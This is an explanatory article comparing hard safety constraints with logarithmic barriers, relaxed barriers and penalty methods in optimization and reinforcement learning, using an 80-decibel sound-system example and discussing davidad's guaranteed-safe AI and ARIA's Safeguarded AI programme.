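# Barrier Penalties and Safety Margins Compared with Hard Safety Constraints

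## What is a hard safety constraint, and why would anyone replace it?

A hard safety constraint is a pass-fail condition on the behaviour of a machine, program or plan. Designers of drones, robots and medical devices already write such conditions, and some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) want them for far more capable systems. The condition usually works alongside an optimizer, any procedure that searches the available plans for the one with the highest score, called the reward. The constraint removes some plans from the search, and the optimizer picks the best of the rest. Whether a plan passes does not depend on how far inside the limit it is, and the alternatives to hard constraints are all attempts to control that distance.

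### A sound system with a limit

Suppose that a sound system chooses a loudness x, measured in decibels (dB), and earns a reward of c points for every decibel, where c is some positive number. Its designers want to protect the listeners' hearing, so they set a limit of 80 dB. The system then faces this problem:

maximize c·x, subject to x ≤ 80.

(With a strict limit, x < 80, the problem would have no solution, because a slightly louder level would always pass as well. The usual convention therefore counts exactly 80 as a pass.)

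The safe set is all levels up to and including 80 dB. Its boundary is 80 dB, where the system only just meets the condition. The slack at a level of x dB is the distance left to the limit, 80 − x, so it is 20 dB at 60 dB and 0.01 dB at 79.99 dB. A margin is slack that a method is designed to keep.

The optimizer chooses exactly 80, with no slack, whether c is a hundredth of a point or a million points. Any level above 80 fails, and at any level below 80 the system can turn the volume up a little, earn more and still pass.

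The value of c does affect how much reward a looser limit adds. If the limit is L, the best attainable reward is c·L, so raising L by one decibel adds c points. This reward gained per unit of loosening is called the multiplier, written λ, so in the example λ = c. The textbook derivation reaches the same answer by adding λ times the slack, 80 − x, to the reward, which gives c·x + λ·(80 − x). At the optimum, the derivative of this sum with respect to x must be zero, so c − λ = 0. A second condition, complementary slackness, requires λ·(80 − x) = 0, so λ and the slack cannot both be positive. Since λ = c and c is positive, the slack must be zero.

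The reward, not the constraint, draws the optimizer to the boundary, and a hard constraint does not counteract this pull until the slack is gone. If listeners disliked loud music and the reward peaked at 70 dB, the optimizer would stop at 70, with 10 dB of slack and a multiplier of zero. But designers seldom write down a limit that the system would never push against, so the case with a positive multiplier is the one that matters.

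Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by trial and error, has the same structure. Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the general problem as maximizing expected reward over all policies π that satisfy f(π) ≤ 0. They review seven common choices of f, which would give the loudness limit different meanings. One caps the expected total of a safety cost over a whole run, so a system might be allowed to exceed 80 dB for an average of ten seconds per evening. Under suitable assumptions, a theorem about such problems shows that the best policy uses the whole allowance. Another choice caps the probability that the system ever enters an unsafe state. The strictest require the cost to stay under its threshold at every step with probability 1, which allows no loud seconds. Under all of them,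 a policy is either feasible or not, and f does not affect how the feasible policies are ranked.

### Where the 80 decibels come from

The example comes from a debate about advanced AI. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, April 2023) used it to explain an idea of David Dalrymple, who writes as "davidad" and later directed a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The argument is that a person can know very little about music, and have no theory of what makes it good, and still be confident that their hearing is safe as long as the sound stays below 80 dB.

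The general claim is the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions), which davidad formulated in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. It says that there is a set of features, understandable to humans, that can be computed for any finite course of events in a model of the world. Each feature is at most zero. According to the hypothesis, humanity is very probably safe from an existential catastrophe if all the features are near zero, and keeping them at zero is feasible with available technology. For the sound system, a suitable feature would be the smaller of 0 and 80 − x. It equals −5 at 85 dB and zero at 80 dB or below, so lowering the volume below 80 dB doesn't increase it.

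The hypothesis requires much less than a full account of human values. Because the plan's purpose is to avoid a catastrophe, most of its requirements are prohibitions, such as not physically hurting people or not raising their probability of dying. These need only be sufficient for safety, so an 80 dB rule is acceptable even though it will forbid some sounds that would have hurt nobody. It is less clear how long the prohibitions would have to keep people safe. Kolly and Segerie describe davidad as optimistic about rules that keep people safe for a few weeks, until someone finds a better solution, and they warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. But davidad had suggested that the top-level policy might run for decades.

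davidad argues for writing such rules formally instead of relying on people to judge outcomes, because human judgement is inconsistent, both between people and within one person. davidad adds that laws have done much to reduce harm by drawing increasingly formal lines around what counts as definitely bad. The proposal is to find a similar property that conservatively implies limits on some of the worst things that could happen.

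### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) made this way of thinking about safety part of a larger framework, giving a common name to a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what its makers are unsure about. A safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system satisfies the specification under the world model, and produces evidence that others can audit. For the sound system, the world model would cover the amplifier, the acoustics of the room and the places where people might stand. The specification would require at most 80 dB at every ear, and the verifier would try to prove that the controller meets this requirement for any piece of music.

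The framework's central requirement is a quantitative safety guarantee, which can take three forms. The most demanding is a formal proof that the system will satisfy the specification for all inputs, relative to the world model. The second is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. The third, for cases where neither is feasible, is an estimate of such a bound that converges as the verifier uses more computation. The world model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of overstating what could happen. Testing alone does not meet this standard, because testers may miss a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users found ways around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had evaluated it for months.

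In the formal definition, a specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of a policy and a world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The pass-fail test comes last, and a policy passes if the verifier's result falls within a "permissible set".

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of the ARIA programme, gives figures for this step. Its sample specification requires a probability below 10⁻⁴ that the AI controller harms anyone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The thesis embeds such specifications in a "gatekeeper" workflow. AI models help human experts write the world model and the specification, other AI models search for a proof, and a simple, trusted program checks the proof. The final instruction is to deploy the system if the probability of an unsafe course of events is no more than p per cent under every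 plausible starting condition. A controller qualifies for deployment whether its proven bound is just under the threshold or one in a billion.

Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". An unlimited score for quietness could lead an optimizer to silence every loudspeaker in town. But capping the score relieves only the pressure that the specification creates. The optimizer is still rewarded for loudness, and that reward alone determines which plan it chooses among those that meet the specification.

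So it matters whether a plan for safe AI contains a separate reward of this sort. In the version that Kolly and Segerie describe, the training reward comes from the list of requirements itself. The conflict remains, however, because some of those requirements describe the task that the system has to accomplish, and rewarding the task creates the same conflict as rewarding loudness.

ARIA has since changed the programme, and its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected, so a dedicated team to build specialised AI for the workflow had lost much of its value. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme thesis (May 2026), Ammann moves £18 million from that work to tools for mathematical modelling and verification, and judges a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before. The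 thesis still uses an upper bound on the probability of harm, compared with doing nothing, as its example of a specification. Among the kinds of evidence that a system meets its specification, Ammann lists control barrier functions, which are one of the alternatives to a plain hard constraint.

### What is wrong with stopping at exactly 80

Under a hard limit of 80 dB, 79.99 dB and 60 dB count as equally safe. This is a problem because the designers could be wrong about at least three things. Their model may be off, for example because a room with bare walls is louder than they calculated. The sensor may be off, and a microphone that reads one decibel low turns an intended 80 dB into an actual 81. The limit itself may also be off, since 80 is a round number and some listeners may have more delicate hearing than others. A one-decibel error in any of these has no consequence at 60 dB, but at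 80 dB even a small error in the wrong direction is a violation. If errors are equally likely in both directions, a system running at 80 dB will be too loud about half the time.

People who set the volume to their own taste would only occasionally come within a tenth of a decibel of the limit. An optimizer whose reward rises with volume goes there every time, so the designers' errors cause harm exactly where the system operates. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a related problem under the name Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A proxy for "harm" may track actual harm well in ordinary situations but stop tracking it under optimization, and they conclude that a specification for a strong optimizer may need to be highly accurate.

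Defenders of hard constraints can reasonably reply that the world model should include the errors. In a simple case from Dalrymple and colleagues, a verifier has proved a policy safe for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy should then satisfy the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and n is 100, that bound is about 90 per cent. Likewise, if the specification limits the probability that the true loudness exceeds 80 dB, and the model includes the microphone's errors, the optimizer has to stay some way below 80 dB.

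This answers much of the complaint, but the edge remains. The optimizer now turns up the volume until the calculated probability of a violation reaches the permitted maximum. The listeners' safety therefore depends on whether the designers described the errors correctly.

### Why keep a hard constraint

The first advantage of a hard constraint is that people can check it. Once someone has measured or proved a bound, the decision takes one comparison with the threshold. Outsiders can read the threshold, dispute it and audit the result without understanding how the system works inside. Dalrymple and colleagues add that parties who hardly trust each other could verify compliance, as states have done under nuclear treaties.

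The second advantage is that no amount of reward can make a violation worthwhile. If the owner of the sound system doubles c, the multiplier doubles and the level stays at 80. If the designers had instead subtracted a fixed number of points for each decibel above the limit, a large enough c would have made it worthwhile to exceed the limit. A regulator who imposes a hard limit therefore doesn't need to know how much the regulated party would gain by breaking it. A hard constraint also leaves the whole safe set open to the owner, whereas a margin of m decibels gives up m·c points of reward.

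Three other methods are designed to keep some slack. A logarithmic barrier adds μ·ln(slack) to the reward, where μ is a positive weight. This term falls without bound as the slack goes to zero, so each further step towards 80 dB reduces the reward more than the one before. A control barrier function h is positive inside the safe set, and the controller must limit how fast h falls, more strictly as h gets smaller. The volume may therefore rise quickly at 60 dB but only slowly at 79. A tightened constraint moves the limit inward by a calculated margin, say from 80 dB to 77.

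A tightened constraint is still pass-fail. If the limit is lowered from 80 dB to 77 dB, the optimizer will choose exactly 77 dB, and the constraint still doesn't favor 60 dB over 76.99 dB. But an error now has to be larger than 3 dB to push the sound above 80 dB.

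## What does a logarithmic barrier do to an optimizer's choice?

With a logarithmic barrier, the sound system's problem becomes:

maximize c·x + μ·ln(80 − x).

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the barrier parameter μ is a positive number of points chosen by the designers. The barrier term is defined only below 80 dB. Each halving of the slack subtracts the same number of points, μ·ln 2 or about 0.69μ, whether the slack shrinks from 20 dB to 10 dB or from 0.02 dB to 0.01 dB. But halving a large slack adds many decibels of loudness and halving a small one adds very few, so at some level turning the volume up further stops being worthwhile.

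### Where the optimizer stops

At the best level, the derivative of the new objective is zero:

c − μ/(80 − x) = 0, so the slack is 80 − x = μ/c.

The second derivative, −μ/(80 − x)², is negative everywhere below 80, so this is the only maximum. If μ is 10 points and c is 1 point per decibel, the system settles at 70 dB.

*Interior-point methods*, a chapter of the textbook *Convex Optimization* by Boyd and Vandenberghe, explains the result as a balance of forces on a particle. The reward pulls the particle towards the limit with a constant force, here c. The barrier pushes it back with a force inversely proportional to its distance from the limit, here μ/(80 − x). The particle rests where the two forces are equal, so tripling c moves it closer to the limit.

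A stronger incentive therefore produces a smaller margin. With μ still at 10, the margin is 1 dB if c is 10 and 0.01 dB if c is 1,000. The chosen level didn't depend on c under the hard constraint, but under the barrier c sets the distance from the limit, and the margin is smallest when the system has the most to gain from loudness.

The reward that the system gives up, however, doesn't depend on c. It loses c points for each of μ/c decibels, which is always μ points in total. Designers who choose μ are therefore choosing how many points the system gives up for safety, and the incentive c determines how many decibels of margin result.

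The same rule holds for many limits at once. Let R(x) be the reward of a plan x and sᵢ(x) its slack under limit number i. The barrier problem is to maximize R(x) + μ·Σ ln sᵢ(x), and at its solution the gradients satisfy

∇R + Σ (μ/sᵢ)·∇sᵢ = 0.

This is the condition for an optimum under hard constraints, with μ/sᵢ in the place of the multiplier λᵢ. So sᵢ·λᵢ = μ for every limit, a relation that Forsgren, Gill and Wright (2002), in *Interior Methods for Nonlinear Optimization*, call perturbed complementarity. Under hard constraints this product is zero. The barrier raises it to μ, which makes both slack and multiplier positive and gives each limit a margin of μ/λᵢ. (Strictly, this λᵢ is the multiplier at the barrier's solution. It approaches the original multiplier as μ shrinks, and in the sound example it equals c throughout.)

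A barrier can also change the optimizer's choice when a hard constraint would not. If the reward is −½(x − 70)², which peaks at 70 dB, a barrier with μ = 10 lowers the choice to about 69.1 dB. If the peak is at exactly 80 dB, the multiplier of the hard limit is zero, but the barrier still leaves a margin of √μ, or about 3.2 dB. Forsgren and colleagues show this with an equivalent example.

### The central path and the price in reward

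Each positive value of μ gives one solution, and these solutions form a curve called the central path. For the sound system, the curve consists of the levels 80 − μ/c, which approach 80 as μ goes to zero.

In a convex problem with m limits, the reward at the barrier's solution is at most mμ below the best reward available under hard constraints. A reward-maximization problem is convex when R and all the slacks are concave functions, meaning that their graphs never bend upwards. Boyd and Vandenberghe also assume that a best plan exists and that at least one plan leaves positive slack under every limit.

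The proof takes only a few steps. Let x_μ be the barrier's solution, set λᵢ = μ/sᵢ(x_μ), and define L(x) = R(x) + Σ λᵢ·sᵢ(x). The gradient of L is zero at x_μ, by the condition above. Since L is concave, x_μ must be its maximum. Any plan x that passes the hard constraints has no negative slack, so R(x) cannot exceed L(x). Therefore

R(x) ≤ L(x) ≤ L(x_μ) = R(x_μ) + mμ,

where the last step holds because each of the m products λᵢ·sᵢ equals μ.

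In the sound example, which has one limit, the loss was μ, exactly equal to the bound. With more limits, the loss can be smaller than the bound. For example, if the system must also stay above 0 dB, with μ = 10 and c = 1, it settles at about 71.2 dB and loses 8.8 points, while the bound is 20. The proof fails for nonconvex problems, because a point with zero gradient may not be the maximum. Forsgren and colleagues plot a problem in two variables where the barrier function has two local optima, and a solver may end up at either.

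### A method for reaching the boundary

Mathematicians developed barriers to find the optimum under hard constraints, and that optimum usually lies on the boundary. Shanno (2012) traces the idea of penalizing points near the boundary to an unpublished 1955 manuscript by the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch. Frisch used the gradient of a function with logarithmic terms to keep a search inside the constraints, but he did not optimize that function. In 1961 Carroll described a barrier based on the inverse of the slack.

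During the 1960s, Fiacco and McCormick developed a general theory of barriers and a practical procedure called the sequential unconstrained minimization technique. The solver begins with a fairly large μ and solves the barrier problem. It then reduces μ and solves again from the point it just found, repeating this until mμ is smaller than the error the user will tolerate. The solver doesn't start with a tiny μ, though that would be simpler, because the barrier's curvature would then change so sharply near the boundary that the usual algorithms would work poorly.

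Barriers later fell out of favor. In the late 1960s, Lootsma and Murray independently showed that the equations a solver must handle become increasingly ill-conditioned, meaning sensitive to small numerical errors, as it nears the solution. *The interior-point revolution in optimization* (Wright, 2005) recounts that nearly all specialists considered the subject finished by the early 1980s. In 1984, Narendra Karmarkar announced a fast method for linear programming, in which the reward and all the limits are linear. A year later, other researchers showed that it was formally equivalent to a logarithmic barrier method. Barriers became the foundation of modern interior-point methods, and the ill-conditioning turned out to be mostly harmless in practice.

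Throughout this history, researchers treated the margin as an error to remove. One test problem in *Interior-point methods* has 100 limits, and the solver stops once the possible loss of reward is below one millionth. That requires a μ below 10⁻⁸. At c = 1, such a μ would leave the sound system within a hundred-millionth of a decibel of its limit. For this purpose, the central path has "no significance beyond the fact that it leads to a solution".

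### Keeping μ fixed

A designer who wants a margin runs the same procedure but keeps μ fixed. The optimizer then stays partway along the central path, at a slack of μ/λ.

In numerical work this displacement is called bias. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) uses the word for the difference between the solutions of a problem with a barrier and those of the original problem, which can reduce the reward that a learned policy earns. The paper's reinforcement learning algorithm has a barrier that recedes as the policy nears the limit, so the policy can reach the constrained optimum without bias. Removing the bias is sensible if the limit is exactly right, but if the limit, the model or the sensor may be wrong, the designer wants the bias as a safety margin.

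Lee, Yang and Park (2026), in *Analysis of Approximate Linear Programming Solution to Markov Decision Problem*, add a barrier of fixed weight to a linear program for choosing actions over time. They prove an upper and a lower bound on the distance between the barrier's solution and the exact one, both proportional to the weight. The lower bound shows that, for this class of problems, the solution stays biased away from the exact optimum as long as the weight is positive. The constraints in their program are consistency conditions on estimated values, not safety limits.

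Some designers need the distance from the limit because their measurements are noisy. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2024), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study systems that must stay within a limit while learning from such measurements. They also keep the barrier's weight fixed. Their estimate of the barrier's gradient divides by a measured slack, so the same measurement error has a larger effect closer to the limit, and the system needs more measurements there to remain safe.

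### What the margin depends on

The margin depends on how the designers write the limit, as well as on μ and the incentive. Every version in the table below uses μ = 10 and c = 1 and allows exactly the levels below 80 dB.

| How the designers write the limit | Margin |
|---|---|
| Slack in decibels, 80 − x | 10 dB |
| Slack in bels (1 bel = 10 dB) | 10 dB |
| Slack squared, for levels below 80 dB | 20 dB |
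| The same limit stated twice | 20 dB |
| A second limit added at 100 dB | 14.1 dB |
| Slack in pascals of sound pressure | 6.7 dB |

Changing from decibels to bels divides the slack by ten. Since ln(s/10) = ln s − ln 10, this only subtracts a constant from the objective, and the best level does not change. Squaring the slack doubles the barrier term, because ln s² = 2·ln s. Stating the limit twice also doubles it. Either change has the same effect as doubling μ.

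A long specification could easily contain the same rule twice by accident. Two teams might each write a rule against excessive noise, or a program might generate the same condition from two documents. Under hard constraints a duplicate changes nothing, but under a barrier it doubles the margin and the resulting loss in objective value. A looser rule also has an effect, even if it excludes no further plans. For example, a limit of 100 dB is redundant when there is already a limit of 80 dB, but its logarithm also increases as the volume goes down, which adds about 4 dB to the margin.

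The last row of the table measures sound by pressure instead of decibels. This conversion is nonlinear because pressure grows exponentially with the decibel level. A level of 80 dB corresponds to 0.2 pascals, so defining the slack as 0.2 minus the pressure gives the same safe set. However, the logarithm of this slack changes at a different rate as the volume rises. Switching between these equally valid measures therefore moves the system from 70 dB to about 73.3 dB.

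The margin also depends on the scale of the reward. If the designers multiply all rewards by ten and leave μ unchanged, the margin shrinks to a tenth of its size. To keep the same margin, they have to multiply μ by ten too.

Carroll's inverse barrier subtracts μ/(80 − x) from the reward instead of adding a logarithm. The derivative is then c − μ/(80 − x)², and the slack is √(μ/c). A stronger incentive still shrinks the margin, but more slowly. If μ is 100, the margin is 10 dB when c is 1. Raising c to 100 reduces it to 1 dB, whereas a logarithmic barrier with the same initial margin would leave only 0.1 dB. The drawback is that the loss of reward, √(μ·c), rises from 10 points to 100. The inverse barrier is also sensitive to units. Writing the slack in bels is equivalent to multiplying μ by ten, which increases the margin by a factor of about 3.2.

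### When μ is very large

A designer who chooses a huge μ for caution may give up much of the loudness that the system is rewarded for. With only an upper limit, the margin μ/c grows in proportion to μ, so the sound system gets quieter as μ increases. With limits on all sides, the choice moves towards the analytic centre, where the product of all the slacks is greatest. If the system must stay between 0 and 80 dB, the analytic centre is 40 dB. At μ = 1,000 and c = 1, the system settles at 40.8 dB, and the reward for loudness has almost no influence on its choice.

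Forsgren and colleagues point out that the analytic centre depends on how the constraints are written, not just on the safe set they define. Adding the redundant limit of 100 dB moves it from 40 dB to about 29 dB. A large μ pulls the optimizer's choice towards this centre, so a designer who relies on one gets a plan that depends heavily on how the limits were written.

If the safe set is unbounded, adding a logarithmic barrier may leave the optimizer with no best plan. Forsgren and colleagues give an example, credited to Powell, which in terms of reward is to maximize 1/(x² + 1) subject to x ≥ 1. Under the hard constraint, the best plan is x = 1. With the barrier, the reward still never falls below zero, while the barrier term μ·ln(x − 1) grows without limit as x increases, so for any positive μ the optimizer can always score more by increasing x further. A logarithmic barrier therefore rewards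 slack without limit, which is the sort of open-ended pressure that Dalrymple and colleagues wanted safety specifications to avoid. The sound system avoids this problem because it loses c points of reward for every decibel it lowers the volume. If its reward levelled off at low volumes, the barrier could keep pushing the volume down.

### Why an infinite penalty can still let the system cross

An optimizer can get past the 80 dB limit even though the barrier term goes to minus infinity there. The barrier would stop an optimizer that moved continuously and always uphill, but real solvers take finite steps. A step can start at a safe level and end beyond the limit without sampling the steep part of the curve in between.

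Newton's method, the standard choice for barrier problems, shows how large the overshoot can be. The solver fits a parabola to the objective at the present point and jumps to the parabola's peak. For the sound system, a full jump from a slack of s leads to a slack of

s·(2 − c·s/μ).

This is negative whenever s is more than twice the final margin μ/c. With μ = 10 and c = 1, a solver that starts at 50 dB has a slack of 30, and its first jump takes the slack to −30, which is 110 dB. Reducing μ causes the same problem. If the system has settled at 70 dB and the solver cuts μ from 10 to 1, the next full jump goes to 160 dB.

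Practical solvers therefore check the slack after each proposed step and shorten the step if it goes too far. A bad proposal wastes a little time when the search runs inside a computer, but listeners hear it when a system learns by trying levels on real loudspeakers. Usmanova and colleagues therefore limit each step in advance, aiming to use no more than half of any slack.

Once the optimizer crosses the limit, the formula can't guide it back. At 85 dB the slack is −5, which has no real logarithm, so the program may stop with an error. *Interior-point methods* handles this by assigning, by convention, an infinite penalty to every point outside the limit, which is a hard constraint. A logarithmic barrier therefore combines a pass-fail condition with a graded term on the safe side, and a program needs both to implement the full method.

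Some variants are worse outside the limit because they return a number with the wrong sign or slope. The inverse barrier subtracts μ/(80 − x), which at 85 dB adds a bonus of μ/5 points. Another variant uses the logarithm of the squared slack, (80 − x)². The square is positive on both sides of 80, so the logarithm is still defined above the limit, where it rises with the volume and adds to the reward for loudness.

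Combining limits can create a similar fault. Forsgren and colleagues note that, inside the limits, the logarithmic barrier for a single condition on a product is identical to the barrier for separate conditions on its two factors. Suppose that two loudspeakers each have a limit of 80 dB, and a programmer merges the limits by requiring the product of the two slacks (80 dB minus each loudspeaker's level) to be positive. A solver that stays within the limits will find the same levels either way. But the product is also positive when both loudspeakers are too loud, so a solver that jumps past both limits will satisfy the merged condition while breaking both original ones.

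### The relaxed barrier

A physical controller can end up outside the limit because of a gust of wind or one bad sensor reading, even if its solver works correctly. With an ordinary barrier, the optimization problem then has no valid starting point, and the control program may fail just when it needs to act. *Relaxed Logarithmic Barrier Function Based Model Predictive Control of Linear Systems* (Feller and Ebenbauer, 2015) studies a barrier that avoids this problem in model predictive control, where a controller plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first and then plans again.

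The relaxed barrier follows the logarithm until the slack falls to a small threshold δ. From there it continues along a different curve, which joins the logarithm smoothly and stays finite at the limit and beyond. In the simplest version the curve is a parabola. For a slack z of δ or less, the penalty −ln z becomes

½·[((z − 2δ)/δ)² − 1] − ln δ.

At z = δ, this function has the same value and slope as −ln z. It keeps rising as z falls below δ, even when z is negative, so a controller outside the limit still has a slope that leads it back. Feller and Ebenbauer also use an exponential curve, exp(1 − z/δ) − 1 − ln δ, which rises faster and so penalizes large violations more heavily.

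In the sound system, the relaxation makes no difference as long as the usual margin μ/c is at least δ. For stronger incentives, the parabola gives a slack of δ·(2 − c·δ/μ). With μ = 10 and δ = 1 dB, the system keeps 10 dB of slack when c is 1 and 1 dB when c is 10, the same as with an ordinary barrier. The slack falls to zero when c is 20, and when c is 100 the system plays at 88 dB. At that same incentive, the exponential version holds the level to 81.3 dB, which still violates the 80 dB limit, while an ordinary barrier would keep it at 79.9 dB.

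The relaxed barrier therefore no longer guarantees in general that the controller will respect the limit, but Feller and Ebenbauer recover the guarantee for some starting states. Under their conditions, the total planned cost, including the barrier terms, falls at every step. If the total at the start is no more than the lowest cost of touching any boundary, the controller can never reach one. Reducing δ raises the cost of touching a boundary, and as δ goes to zero, the set of protected starting states grows to cover every state from which the original controller could have met its limits. For a wider set of starting states, designers can choose the relaxation so that violations stay within a preset tolerance.

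## Can a large reward outweigh a safety penalty?

Instead of forbidding levels above 80 dB, the designers could charge for them. With a fixed penalty, the sound system's problem becomes:

maximize c·x − w·max(0, x − 80).

The designers set the weight w in advance as the number of points the system loses for each decibel above the limit. At 80 dB or below the penalty is zero, so a fixed penalty gives the system no more reason to stay further below the limit than a hard constraint does. A logarithmic barrier acts below the limit. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, contrasts penalty methods, which allow violations but penalize them, with barrier methods, which keep every trial plan strictly inside the limit.

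### When the weight is high enough

Suppose that w is 2 and c is 1. Each extra decibel adds one point of reward. Above 80 dB, it also incurs a two-point penalty, so the system stops at exactly 80 dB, as it would under a hard constraint.

If c rises to 4, each decibel above the limit adds four points of reward and two points of penalty, so the system keeps turning the volume up. If the amplifier can reach 120 dB, the system plays at 120 dB, where it incurs 80 points of penalty and gains 160 points of extra reward. The level stays at 80 dB until c passes 2, then jumps to 120 dB, so designers who watched the system while c rose from 1 to 1.9 would have seen nothing wrong. With a barrier, raising c from 1 to 4 would cut the margin to a quarter of its size, but the level would stay below 80 dB.

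The threshold is the multiplier λ, which equals c in this example. The same holds for any convex problem in which a best plan exists and at least one plan has positive slack. Milosevic and colleagues give a short proof. Let R(x) be the reward of a plan and s(x) its slack, which is negative for a violation. Let x* be the best plan under the hard constraint. Because the problem is convex, x* also maximizes R(x) + λ·s(x) over all plans, including those that break the limit. If w is greater than λ, then for any plan x that breaks the limit,

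R(x) + w·s(x) < R(x) + λ·s(x) ≤ R(x*) + λ·s(x*) = R(x*).

The left-hand side is the plan's score after the penalty. The first step holds because s(x) is negative, and the last holds because λ and the slack at x* cannot both be positive. Every plan that violates the constraint therefore scores less than x*. Plans that satisfy the constraint incur no penalty, so the optimizer ranks them by reward alone. It therefore picks the same plan as it would under the hard constraint, a property mathematicians call exactness.

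If w is less than λ, the optimizer exceeds the limit. Exceeding it by a small amount δ adds about λ·δ to the reward, by the definition of the multiplier, and the penalty subtracts only w·δ. The size of the violation depends on how quickly the marginal reward falls. For example, if the reward is −½(x − 90)², which peaks at 90 dB, and the limit is 80 dB, the multiplier is 10. With a weight of 4, the level rises to 86 dB, where the reward increases at 4 points per decibel, the same rate as the penalty. With a weight of 10 or more, the level stays at 80 dB.

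Designers seldom know the multiplier in advance, and it changes with the incentive. One remedy is to bound the incentive. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026) trains a driving controller in which a neural network can adjust the reward weights, but requires them to sum to one. This bounds the multipliers, so a fixed penalty for leaving the road stays above them in practice.

Real systems often respond to the weight more gradually than the sound system does. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a house with a heat pump that had to save energy while keeping the temperature within a comfort band. They tried twelve weights between 0.02 and 2. Most of the change in energy use came at weights between about 0.05 and 0.4. Above that range, the energy needed to avoid one more kelvin-hour of discomfort (one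 degree outside the band for one hour) grew about a hundredfold. Switching from the largest weight to a hard-constraint formulation still raised energy use by 7 to 33 per cent and further reduced violations of the comfort band.

The result also depends on the shape of the penalty. If the designers use a penalty of (w/2)·(x − 80)² above the limit, a very small violation adds almost no penalty, so the system settles above the limit, at 80 + c/w. With w = 2, that is 80.5 dB when c is 1 and 82 dB when c is 4. A quadratic penalty thus keeps the level from rising to 120 dB, but no finite weight brings it down to 80.

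### The case for constraints over penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that machine learning relies too much on penalties. If a requirement is non-negotiable, they say, researchers should state it as a constraint and then look for a method that solves the constrained problem. Their target is a particular kind of penalty, the weighted sum, which charges for the whole constrained quantity and not only for the part above the limit. For the sound system, it would be

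maximize c·x − w·x.

The weighted sum no longer contains the 80 dB limit. If w is below c, the system plays as loudly as it can, and if w is above c, it falls silent. At w = c, every level scores zero, so 80 dB ties with every other level. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a weighted sum is justified in a limited sense for convex problems, because the constrained optimum is among the optima of the weighted sum when the weight equals the multiplier.

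In nonconvex problems, which include nearly all of deep learning, it can happen that no penalty weight gives the best plan under the hard constraint. Their example, restated as a reward, is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to maximize −cos x, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5. The reward rises with x, so the best plan under the constraint is at the boundary, x = π/6. Replacing the constraint with a penalty of weight w gives the weighted sum −cos x − w·sin x. For every w ≥ 0, its graph curves upward over the whole interval, so its highest point is always at one of the ends and never at π/6. A weight below 1 gives x = π/2, where sin x is twice the limit, and a weight above 1 gives x = 0, where the reward is lowest.

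Their second complaint is that finding a suitable weight takes a lot of work. In one experiment, a linear classifier had to sort 200 points from two equal groups while assigning at least 70 per cent of them to one class. Ramirez and colleagues tried 19 positive weights from 0.0001 to 100. With the thirteen smallest, the penalty had almost no effect, and the share assigned to that class stayed near 50 per cent. With the five largest, the classifier put practically every point in that class. Only a weight of 2.15 gave a result in between, with 76 per cent of the points in that class and an accuracy of 74 per cent.

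Ramirez and colleagues compared this with a Lagrangian method, which raises the weight while the model violates the requirement and lowers it while the model meets the requirement with room to spare. With this method, the designer chooses how fast the weight adapts. At 12 of the 19 speeds tested, the model ended at exactly the required 70 per cent, with an accuracy of 80 per cent. At three more, it ended just short, at 69.75 per cent, as sometimes happens with a method that aims for the boundary. They also acknowledge that a model may meet a requirement on its training data but violate it on new data.

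The third complaint is that a penalty changes what a requirement means, because the optimizer may trade it for performance and people have to check afterwards whether the model meets it. The critics argue that this makes it easier to relax or obscure the requirement for a modest gain. They do not object to penalties for soft preferences, which have no natural threshold.

Much of this argument does not apply to fixed penalties as defined here, and a footnote in the paper exempts methods that penalize only violations. In the cosine example, a fixed penalty finds the right plan if the weight w is large enough. The plan at π/6 scores about −0.87 and the plan at π/2 scores −w/2, so any w above √3, or about 1.73, is sufficient. A weight that merely exceeds the multiplier at π/6, which is 0.58, may not be enough. A weight of 1 still favors the plan with the largest violation available, because the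 multiplier measures only the gain from a small violation.

*Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) shows that the convex result also holds without convexity if there are finite multipliers for which no plan's reward, plus its slacks weighted by those multipliers, exceeds the best reward under the hard constraints. Each penalty weight then needs to exceed only its own multiplier. The cosine example fails this condition because the plan at π/2 requires a multiplier of at least 1.73, while the plan at 0 requires one of at most 0.27. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

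Sometimes no penalty weight is large enough, even when the penalty applies only to violations. If the sound system were rewarded for sound pressure, which grows exponentially with the decibel level, and its amplifier had no maximum output, then the reward at a loud enough level would outweigh any fixed penalty per decibel over the limit.

### How a barrier fares against the same complaints

A logarithmic barrier never makes a violation worthwhile, whether or not the problem is convex, because no finite reward can offset an infinite penalty. It can also find plans that a weighted sum misses. In the cosine example, a barrier with μ = 0.01 puts the best plan at about x = 0.50, just inside the limit, and the best plan approaches π/6 as μ shrinks. But with μ = 0.1, the best plan is x = 0, which is as overcautious as the result of a weighted sum with a heavy penalty.

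The complaint about tuning applies to barriers in full, because μ alone does not tell the designers what margin to expect. The consequences of a bad choice are milder, since a poor μ leaves too much or too little slack but does not permit a violation. (The relaxed barrier is an exception, because a strong enough incentive can outweigh it.)

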